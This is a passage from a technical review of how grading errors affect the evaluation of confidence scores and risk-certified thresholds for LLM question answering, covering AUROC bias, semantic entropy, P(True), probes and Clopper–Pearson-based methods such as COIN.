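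Of the 200 accepted answers, 12 are wrong, so the true risk is 6%. The grader marks ten as wrong, six correctly and four by mistake, so the measured risk is 5%. Correcting this with the grader's overall error rates gives an estimated risk of (0.05 − 0.05)/0.65, or zero. Using its error rates on accepted answers instead gives 6%, which matches the true risk.

The false pass rate may be higher among accepted answers because a judge and an answering model can make the same confident mistakes. Ilia and Aziz found signs of this when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers to TriviaQA questions. The wrong answers it passed tended to score high on one confidence measure, based on the probability the model gave to the answer's words. The evidence is thin because they used only 100 answers, but they are right to warn that a grader's errors and a confidence score's errors are not usually independent. An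 operator should therefore check the grader together with the score that will select the answers.

Good selection makes this check harder, since it leaves few wrong answers to audit. The false pass rate of 50% in the table comes from 12 answers, and its 95% interval is 25–75%. To reduce the margin to ten points either way, the operator would need about 96 wrong answers. Finding that many would mean labelling 1,600 accepted answers if the true risk is 6%, or 4,800 if it is 2%. A random sample of all the system's answers would have to be twice as large, because half of them are rejected.

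Kappa is unreliable here as well. In an audit of text extracted from court judgments, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) notes that kappa is unstable when most items receive the same rating. Kappa is 0.52 among the 200 accepted answers, but it would have been 0.65 if the grader had caught two more wrong answers.

When the true risk is low, it can be better to ignore the grader and count the errors that people find. The 12 errors in 200 accepted answers give an interval of about 3–10%. Using the same 200 labels to correct the grader's verdicts on an unlimited number of accepted answers gives a wider interval, about 1–11%. PPI++ would make the interval from direct counting at most about 15% narrower.

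Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive when the correction beats direct counting for a fixed number of human labels. If the false pass and false fail rates are equal and the grader can label unlimited answers, the results are:

| Each error rate | True risk at which correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6–94% |
| 10% | 17–83% |
| 15% | never |

Even a judge that errs 5% of the time in each direction does not help when the true risk is 5%. None of the seven judges tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough to beat direct counting, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier dataset.

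The best audit for selective prediction samples accepted answers much more heavily than rejected ones. If the operator hasn't chosen a threshold yet, the audit can favour high-confidence answers instead. Either way, the operator can use each answer's recorded chance of selection to weight the results back to the full population. Tests that certify a threshold also use human labels of accepted answers.

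### When people disagree

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people do not disagree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. But careful people disagree often enough to matter. The two reviewers for *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements, with a kappa of 0.82, and the judge's kappa was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other. Ilia and Aziz report a kappa between people of 0.88 on TriviaQA but only 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

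Some disagreements are slips, which a third labeller can correct. Uncorrected slips distort the measured false pass rate most when wrong answers are rare. If labellers mistakenly mark 2% of the 188 correct accepted answers as wrong, they add about four answers to the 12 that are wrong. The grader will probably have passed all four, so its false pass rate appears to be 10/16, or 63%, instead of 6/12, or 50%. Labellers should therefore recheck apparent false passes, along with a sample of the answers on which they agreed with the grader, so that the second check does not favour the grader.

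Other disagreements come from how correctness is defined. The labellers for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* judged whether answers were true, while EVOUNA's original labellers compared them with the references. By the paper's weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers labelled wrong in EVOUNA are factually correct. An audit that uses one definition therefore can't measure the grader's error rates under the other.

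Even with a shared definition, labellers will disagree on some answers. The paper recalculated its main results using each labeller's verdict in turn on every disputed answer, and the results held. An operator can run a similar check on the true risk. Suppose the two labellers disagreed on 10 of the 200 accepted answers, and the third person marked five of those wrong. The reported risk is 6%, but it would be 3.5% if all ten counted as correct and 8.5% if all ten counted as wrong. Labelling more answers would not narrow that range, but a more precise definition might.

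## Scoring confidence in a free-text answer

For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the confidence score. A free-text answer has no such number, so researchers have proposed many substitutes, which differ in how much computation and model access they require. Comparing these substitutes requires labeling answers as correct or incorrect, and grading mistakes can lead an operator to choose the wrong substitute.

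### AUROC, the usual measure of a score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_correct > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_correct = s_wrong)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. The ten multiple-choice questions at the start had seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scored higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. The confident wrong answer about vitamin C is in four of the other five pairs.

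AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but a strict threshold depends only on the top of it. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 can still be highest for a few wrong answers, so that no threshold achieves a very low risk. Some papers therefore report AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC also falls when the model answers more questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, AURC improved in 28 of 36 comparisons, often even though AUROC had fallen.

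### The probability of the words

A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

This score costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the numbers, although some commercial services do not reveal them. Its weakness is length. Every factor is below 1, so each additional token lowers the product. In this fictitious example about the Harry Potter films, each word is one token:

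| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Felton | 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Tom Felton played Draco Malfoy in all eight films, from 2001 to 2011 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Rupert Grint | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

By sequence probability, the wrong name ranks above the correct sentence. The geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, corrects this. (Perplexity is its inverse, and so an uncertainty score.)

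But averaging over all the tokens can hide low confidence in the words that matter. If the model gives each token of "Rupert Grint" a probability of 0.5, the name alone scores 0.5. If the name comes at the end of a sentence with ten other words at 0.99 each, the score rises to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over the tokens of the final short answer.

### Agreement among repeated answers

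A model can also split its probability among many wordings of the same answer, so each wording gets a low probability even when their total is high. Sampling several answers to a question and comparing their meanings avoids this problem. The simplest score is the share of samples that agree with the answer the system gives. Ilia and Aziz tested a looser version, the share of samples that do not contradict that answer.

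Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Suppose a model gives these five answers to the question about Draco Malfoy:

1. "Tom Felton"
2. "It was Tom Felton."
3. "Rupert Grint"
4. "Tom Felton played him."
5. "Felton"

A program puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other as an answer to the question. Here four answers form one cluster and "Rupert Grint" forms another, so the cluster shares are 0.8 and 0.2. With p_c for the share of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

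H = −Σ p_c ln p_c = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

If all five answers named Felton, H would be zero. If the program compared the answers' exact words instead of their meanings, it would count five different answers and give an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, the same as for five different actors. If the entailment classifier mistakenly separated "Felton" from "Tom Felton", H would rise to 0.95.

Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question rather than about a particular answer, and the system accepts an answer when the entropy is low. If the system answered "Rupert Grint", H would still be 0.50, even though only 20% of the samples agree with that answer. With five samples, H can take only seven different values, so many questions tie. Some versions weight each cluster by the sequence probabilities of its answers instead of counting them, which brings back the length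 problem.

Drawing more samples gives a finer score but takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues draw ten, which means generating ten extra answers and comparing up to 45 pairs in both directions. More samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it always writes that vitamin C helps blood to clot, the semantic entropy is zero.

### Asking the model about its own answer

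A cheaper method shows the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

This takes one short extra prompt and needs token probabilities. It also avoids the length problem, because the reply is a single word however long the answer is.

Early results for P(True) and similar scores depended heavily on the model. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers to each question in TruthfulQA, then used each score to pick one answer per question and to rank the chosen answers. With Google's PaLM-2, AUROC was 0.40 for sequence probability, 0.50 for its length-normalised version and 0.74 for a score like P(True). With OpenAI's GPT-3, the score like P(True) had an AUROC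 of only 0.48, no better than guessing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the small OPT-2.7B, P(True) had an AUROC of about 0.51 on CoQA.

Stated confidence is simpler still. The operator prompts the model to write its confidence as a number along with its answer, which works even when the operator can't see any probabilities. But models tend to write high numbers whether or not they are right. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly had an average stated confidence of 1.00 on correct answers and 0.98 on wrong ones.

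One remedy is to train for calibration, so that answers with a stated confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Luo and colleagues argue that selective prediction instead needs confidence scores that separate correct answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always states 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Separation is also possible without good calibration, as when a model states 0.52 for every correct answer and 0.51 for every wrong one.

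They therefore reward the model according to how its confidence ranks. In a batch of N answers sorted from least to most confident, the answer in position r has the weight

w(r) = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

A correct answer earns its weight and a wrong one loses it. In a batch of five, the least confident answer has a weight of 0.2 and the most confident 2.28, so a confident error costs about 11 times as much as a hesitant one. The results on HotpotQA show the difference from the other kinds of training:

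| Training reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Confidence ranking | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The confidence columns cover only questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't affect them. Training on ranking clearly improved selection despite worse calibration, but a third of the most confident answers were still wrong.

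The evidence is weaker for strict risk targets. Luo and colleagues applied the HotpotQA-trained models to MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. The model trained on ranking reached 78.9%, but it answered only 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 38. The 95% interval for that accuracy is 64–89%. The model trained for calibration reached 72.2% on about 18 answers, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant. The method also needs answers that a program can check during training, and Luo and colleagues list open-ended generation as outside its scope.

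Stated confidence remains imprecise even in larger and newer models. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each model listed the facts it needed, rated its confidence in each one, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. This method used three model calls per question and reduced risk from 13.1% to 10.3% at 87.6% coverage. About 69% of the withheld answers would have been correct, compared with about 87% if answers had been withheld at random, so the ratings carry some information, but not much.

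### Scores trained on labelled answers

An operator with labelled answers can train a score directly. In 2023, Chen and colleagues did this with ASPIRE, which first tunes a small model to answer questions and then tunes it to label its own answers as correct or wrong. The confidence score combines both steps:

score = 0.75 × mean log-probability + 0.25 × log P(correct)

On CoQA, with OPT-2.7B, ASPIRE reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy, without needing repeated samples. Training used 50,000 questions per dataset. But in both training and testing, the correctness labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The result therefore shows that ASPIRE predicts this overlap, which is not quite the same as correctness.

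A probe is a cheaper trained score. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on at most 10,000 labelled answers per dataset and compared them with three untrained scores. They used three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and set each threshold so that all the scores had the same coverage, 56% on average. A good score should withhold mostly wrong answers:

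| Score | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55% |
| Mean log-probability | 59% |
| P(True) | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | 85% |

The figure for random choice follows from the reported risks and coverages. Mean log-probability was barely better than random choice, probably because these models reason before they answer. A model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer, so the words are highly probable even if they are wrong.

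At the same coverage, the probe performed about as well as semantic entropy, with an average risk of 31.5% against 31.3%. After Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy and refitted the probes, the probe was slightly better, at 26.0% against 27.4%. The same training often weakened the untrained scores on Llama-3.1-8B, so an operator who updates the answering model should retest the confidence score.

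The costs compare as follows:

| Score | Extra cost per answer | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence or mean log-probability | almost none | token probabilities |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | several more answers and many comparisons | text only, if clusters are counted |
| P(True) | one short prompt | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | a few words, or a few extra calls | text only |
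| Probe | almost none | internal activations and thousands of labelled answers |

A probe is the best choice for an operator who runs an open model and already has labels. With a closed model, agreement among samples is usually worth the extra sampling if errors are serious. But no score is best in every setting. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven untrained scores by AUROC with human labels, using four small models and three sets of 100 questions. Five different scores came first in at least one of the 12 combinations, and the share of uncontradicted samples came first in three and last in two. Some of this variation is chance, since with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval is about 0.65–0.85. Operators still have to test the candidate scores on their own questions, and the results will depend on the grader.

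### When the grader's errors are unrelated to the score

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied how grading errors affect AUROC. They compared eight scores using seven graders, four datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters. The scores ranked differently depending on the grader. To see which graders to trust, they had four people compare each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B with its reference. A judge model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check consistency between texts, agreed most closely with the people.

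Grading errors can be unrelated to the confidence score or share a cause with it. They are unrelated if the grader is equally likely to fail a correct answer whether its score is high or low, and equally likely to pass a wrong answer whether its score is high or low.

The effect of unrelated errors is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and v the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Draw one answer from each group. There are three possibilities:

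- Both labels are right, with probability qv. The answer marked correct scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − q)(1 − v). The comparison is reversed, so the probability is 1 minus the true AUROC.
- One label is wrong. Both answers are then correct or both are wrong, so the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (q + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

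In the 400-answer audit, the lenient grader marked 302 answers correct, and 266 of them were correct, so q is 0.88. It marked the other 98 wrong, and 84 of them were wrong, so v is 0.86. The factor is therefore 0.74. With this grader, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.72, and one of 0.70 as 0.65.

In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" under such errors, but also say that values can drift toward 0.5. Their appendix describes it as "biased toward 0.5", and the equation shows that the appendix is right. The measured AUROC is too close to 0.5 on average, and labeling more answers does not correct this. AUROC scores keep their order provided that q + v is greater than 1, but the gaps between them shrink. With gaps scaled by a factor of 0.74, an operator needs roughly 1.8 times as many answers to detect the same difference.

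*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler factor, 1 − 2p, for labels that each flip with probability p. It agrees with the equation above only if half of the answers are correct. If 90% are correct and 10% of the labels flip, the factor is 0.49, not the 0.80 that 1 − 2p gives, because half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. AUROC is therefore especially sensitive to label errors when a system is accurate.

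Because the loss is proportional to the distance from 0.5, the best scores lose the most. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same pattern for random errors in balanced data, and warns that the loss can be much larger when errors fall in unfavorable places. Ilia and Aziz found larger distortions than shrinkage alone would produce. Averaged over their 12 combinations, the truly best score ranked 1.7 out of seven under graders that agreed well with people. Under poor graders it ranked 4.4, slightly worse than the 4 expected from a random ordering. Small samples explain part of this, but they also trace it to links between the scores and particular kinds of grading error.

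### When the errors share a cause with the score

Answer length is the clearest shared cause of low confidence scores and grading errors. Sequence probability is lower for long answers, and ROUGE-L often marks long correct answers wrong. Sequence probability therefore appears better at detecting wrong answers than it is, because some of the answers marked wrong are correct but long.

Suppose a model gives two short and two long correct answers, and one short and one long wrong answer. A confidence score that ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. If the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones correctly, only the two short correct answers pass, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.88. More data would not correct this error, which could make a useless score appear better than a good one.

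Santilli and colleagues observed this bias. Answer length alone was competitive with the actual confidence scores when word overlap or embedding similarity supplied the labels, but it came last when the judge model or AlignScore did. The bias can also make the measured AUROC too low, if a grader tends to mark as wrong the answers that a score ranks high.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much scores change when a judge model replaces ROUGE-L. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and the other from GPT-4o-mini. These are the average AUROCs:

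| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

The last three scores measure how spread out the model's internal activations are. An operator using ROUGE-L labels would choose eRank for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral, but semantic entropy is best for both with the judge's labels. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge's labels lowered the measured performance of all six scores on Mistral but raised it for three of them on Llama, so ROUGE-L does not always overstate how well a score works.

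The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 45.9%", is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper got 45.9% by dividing the drop by the lower number. As a share of the original value, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

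Length explains much, but not all, of the change. EigenScore and eRank had correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with answer length and fell sharply, but perplexity on Llama had a correlation of 0.84 and did not fall. In a separate experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, raised the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on Natural Questions.

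Length also gives some information about whether an answer is correct. When the models saw five example answers first, wrong answers tended to be longer, even by the judge's labels. The average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71, close to semantic entropy's 0.73. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues, who found length to be the worst score under a judge. Their prompt asked for one brief, complete sentence, which may have left less variation in length. A correlation with length does not prove that a score is bad, and the operator needs labels that do not themselves depend on length.

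In *The Illusion of Progress*, people also graded 200 of the answers. The judge's labels agreed with theirs better than ROUGE-L's did, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.14, but about a quarter of the answers that the judge marked wrong were right. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these figures don't show how well either grades ordinary answers.

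A stable AUROC does not show that the correctness labels are right. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), replacing word overlap with a judge model raised the share of answers marked correct from 25.9% to 54.6%, but the AUROC of one confidence score moved only from 0.571 to 0.599, with overlapping confidence intervals. An operator might reasonably keep the same score after such a change, but the measured risk at any threshold could be very different.

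Researchers can also make a favoured method look better by choosing a grader that suits it. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grader that made each confidence score look best. A score based on the least probable token in the answer ranked among the top three in 12.5% of cases with their reference grading, and in 50% with the most favourable grader. They recommend calculating AUROC with each of several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation, but averaging does not remove mistakes that the judges share.

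### One model as both judge and confidence source

The shared cause of errors in the score and the grade can be the model itself. P(True) and a judge prompt contain nearly the same question, so a model that gives a false answer a high score will also tend to mark it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate a score's measured performance, though they expect the effect to be limited when the judge makes few errors.

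Without a reference answer, using the same model to score confidence and judge correctness can severely distort the evaluation. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When asked whether each answer is true, it outputs "True" for 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If the system accepts the answers marked "True", the true risk is 10/70, or 14%, and this two-valued score has an AUROC of 0.76. If the same model then acts as the judge and repeats its verdicts, the measured risk is 0% and the AUROC is 1.00. Giving the judge a reference answer would expose many of the ten errors, but probably not all.

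The labels should therefore come from a different model. This also applies to trained scores, because a probe trained on one judge's labels learns some of that judge's mistakes, and testing it with the same judge hides them. Zhang and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing.

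## Setting the threshold when the labels are right

Once the operator has a confidence score, they need a threshold. Suppose for now that every correctness label is right. Even then, the risk on future questions will differ by chance from the risk measured on the calibration set. The operator can allow for this with an upper bound on the risk that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

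### The procedure

1. Choose the target risk α, the failure probability δ and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any labels.
2. Sort the calibration answers from most to least confident.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the wrong answers among them, k.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true risk from n and k.
5. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is at or below α. If none passes, abstain on every question or collect more labels.

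Step 4 treats the accepted answers like tosses of a biased coin. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a short proof that this is correct. If someone fixes a threshold in advance and the questions are independent, each accepted answer is wrong with the same probability R, the true risk at that threshold. The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of R that solves

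P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) = δ

If the true risk were higher than this bound, the probability of k or fewer errors would be less than δ. The bound is therefore below the true risk with probability at most δ.

In this fictitious example, a model answers 1,000 calibration questions and gets 300 wrong. Both α and δ are 5%. The last column uses δ/6 instead of δ, a correction for testing six thresholds:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Measured risk | Bound at δ | Bound at δ/6 |
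|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.70 | 450 | 14 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 0.60 | 600 | 27 | 4.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| none | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

Without the correction, the procedure picks 0.70 and accepts 45% of the answers. A threshold of 0.60 has a measured risk below 5%, but the bound on its risk is too high. The strictest threshold also fails, even though it has no errors, because 40 answers are too few.

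### How many accepted answers a threshold needs

With no errors, the equation for the bound simplifies to (1 − R)ⁿ = δ. The threshold passes if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

so certifying a 5% risk at 95% confidence takes 59 accepted answers without an error. If the threshold accepts a tenth of all answers, the operator has to label about 590 to get them.

Requiring no errors at all is harsh on good systems. A system with a true risk of 2% gets 59 answers in a row right only 30% of the time. Larger samples leave room for a few errors:

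| Errors | Accepted answers needed | Measured risk | Chance of passing with a true risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% | 92% |

These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tests 23 rules can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by 23. The operator then needs 120 accepted answers without an error, since ln(0.05/23) / ln 0.95 = 119.5. The correction works because the chance that at least one of the 23 tests goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances.

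### COIN on TriviaQA

COIN, the selective-prediction method by Wang and colleagues, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to an uncertainty score. It accepts an answer if the score is at or below a threshold t. With m accepted calibration answers, w of them wrong, the bound and the chosen threshold are

bound(t) = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)

chosen t = the largest t such that bound(t′) ≤ α for all t′ ≤ t

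BetaInv is a standard function for quantiles of the beta distribution, and it gives the same bound as the binomial equation. A second version of COIN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a simple margin to the measured risk:

bound(t) = w/m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

The Hoeffding bound is quicker to compute but much looser. With α and δ at 5%, it needs 600 accepted answers without an error instead of 59.

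Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored uncertainty with semantic entropy and labelled answers by sentence similarity. They set δ to 5% and randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The average error rate among accepted test answers stayed below the target across the range of targets they tried. The exact version came close to the target, while the Hoeffding version stayed further below it. At a 19% target, COIN accepted up to 40 percentage points more of the correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method with a different kind of guarantee.

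The guarantee is that at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a true risk above the target α, so an average error rate below α is weak evidence that it holds. If α is 15%, the error rate could average 14% across trials and still exceed 15% in a third of them.

One of the paper's comparisons gives a rough idea of how often the error rate exceeded the target. It tested Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a 25% target. The Hoeffding version scored 0.92 for the share of correct answers accepted, and the exact version scored 0.79. The difference must come from the scoring, which counts a trial as zero if its test error exceeds the target. Wang and colleagues credit the choice of bound, but the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the exact one, so the Hoeffding version can't accept more answers from the same split. If both versions used the same splits, test error exceeded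 the target in at least 13% of the exact version's trials.

The error rate on a test set can exceed the target in more than 5% of trials without violating the guarantee, because it also varies by chance. If the calibration and test sets are the same size and the true risk exceeds the target in only 5% of trials, the test error rate would exceed it in roughly 12%. Checking the guarantee directly requires a test set much larger than the calibration set, or simulated data with a known true risk.

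### Whether COIN needs a correction

Wang and colleagues say that their rule "circumvents the need for conservative multiple hypothesis testing corrections". Their argument depends on every stricter threshold also passing. Taken literally, this condition stops the rule from accepting any answers. The strictest threshold accepts only one answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. This is above any useful target, so the strictest threshold fails, and therefore every looser one does too.

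COIN did accept answers in the experiments, so the code must have used a different rule. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler one in their implementation notes. It takes the largest threshold whose bound is at or below α and sets no condition on stricter thresholds. This rule can accept answers, but it needs a correction. Each threshold with a true risk above α has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and searching through hundreds of thresholds creates many chances for this error.

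Suppose the score is unrelated to correctness and the true risk is just above the 5% target at every threshold. A test of one threshold wrongly passes about 5% of the time. If the operator instead checks the bound after each of the 181 most confident answers, at least one threshold wrongly passes about 12% of the time, more than twice the stated failure probability. The harm is small here because the true risk barely exceeds the target.

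A good score leaves fewer thresholds near the target, so a search is less likely to choose one whose true risk is too high. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) simulated a rule similar to COIN's that starts at the first passing threshold and loosens it until one fails. With δ at 10%, the true risk exceeded the target in only 3–4% of 20,000 simulated calibration sets in each of four settings. COIN's simpler rule may therefore often work in practice, but neither rule has a proof, and an operator who quotes a failure probability of 5% needs one.

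Dong and Shinnou's method has the same gap between proof and procedure. Their theorem assumes a fixed list of K thresholds, each tested at δ/K. Their published algorithm instead tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Cheaper corrections

The Bonferroni correction is valid, but in the 1,000-answer example it raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 and cuts coverage from 45% to 30%. It overcorrects because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) suggests a bootstrap that accounts for this overlap and can give much tighter bounds.

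Fixed-sequence testing does not divide δ among the thresholds. The operator fixes an order of thresholds in advance, tests each one at the full δ, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the true risk rises and falls along the order. Adding thresholds does not make each test stricter, so *ACTIS* (2026), a method for tuning filters with two thresholds, can use lists of 500. However, one unlucky failure ends the search, even if later thresholds would have passed.

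COIN's rule as written is a fixed-sequence test that starts at the wrong threshold. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) reports the same problem with a system that suppresses hospital alarms. In 15 of 18 runs, the smallest threshold suppressed no alarms, so the bound was 100%. An earlier version that tested thresholds in ascending order certified none of its 45 combinations of data split and risk budget.

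The remedy is to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers to pass. In the 1,000-answer example, a sequence that starts at 0.95 fails its first test and yields no valid threshold. A sequence that starts at 0.90 passes at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, then fails at 0.60. The operator can therefore use 0.70, which gives 45% coverage with a valid guarantee, provided that they chose the starting point without looking at the labels.

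*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration answers. Twenty is still too few for a strict target, because with Kotte's version of the Hoeffding bound and a δ of 10%, a threshold that accepts 20 answers can't pass any target below 27%.

Balaji calculates the starting point from the minimum number of error-free answers. He takes the thresholds from separate training data and starts at one expected to accept one to four times that minimum, choosing the multiple by simulation before calibration. He tested this on school mathematics problems from GSM8K with seven small models, three confidence scores and only 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target was three quarters of each model's overall error rate. With a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 thresholds, a threshold passed for 10% of calibration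 sets, and average coverage was 5%. With the fixed sequence, a threshold passed for 28% of sets, and average coverage was 16%.

More labels help only if the score is good. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate, using a target of 12% and a δ of 10%. With an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 calibration problems were enough to find a threshold most of the time, and about 500 were enough to accept half of the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to accept half.

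### What the failure probability covers

The guarantee counts a calibration set as a success if the procedure finds no threshold, since a system that never answers makes no errors. But an operator uses only the thresholds that the procedure does find. Balaji shows that

P(true risk > α, given that a threshold passes) ≤ δ / P(a threshold passes)

If δ is 5% and a threshold passes for half of all calibration sets, a passing threshold can have up to a 10% chance of being unsafe. If one passes for only 5% of calibration sets, every passing threshold could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, a threshold passed for 0.5% of calibration sets and was unsafe in 52% of those cases. The true risk usually exceeded the target by only a small amount, with a median 12% above it (11.2% for a 10% target). An operator should therefore estimate the chance of finding a threshold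 before calibrating, and distrust any threshold found when that chance was very low.

Other methods promise less in order to accept more. Lin and Dong call theirs A-CRC-QA. It gives each calibration answer a loss, in a form they take from *LEC* (2025):

- 0 if the system abstains
- −α if it accepts a correct answer
- 1 − α if it accepts a wrong answer

The average loss is zero or less exactly when the share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most α. At a 5% target, each accepted wrong answer adds 0.95 to the total loss and each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.05, so 19 correct answers offset one wrong answer. A-CRC-QA adds a margin of (1 − α)/(n + 1), where n is the size of the whole calibration set, which is about the same as counting one extra wrong answer.

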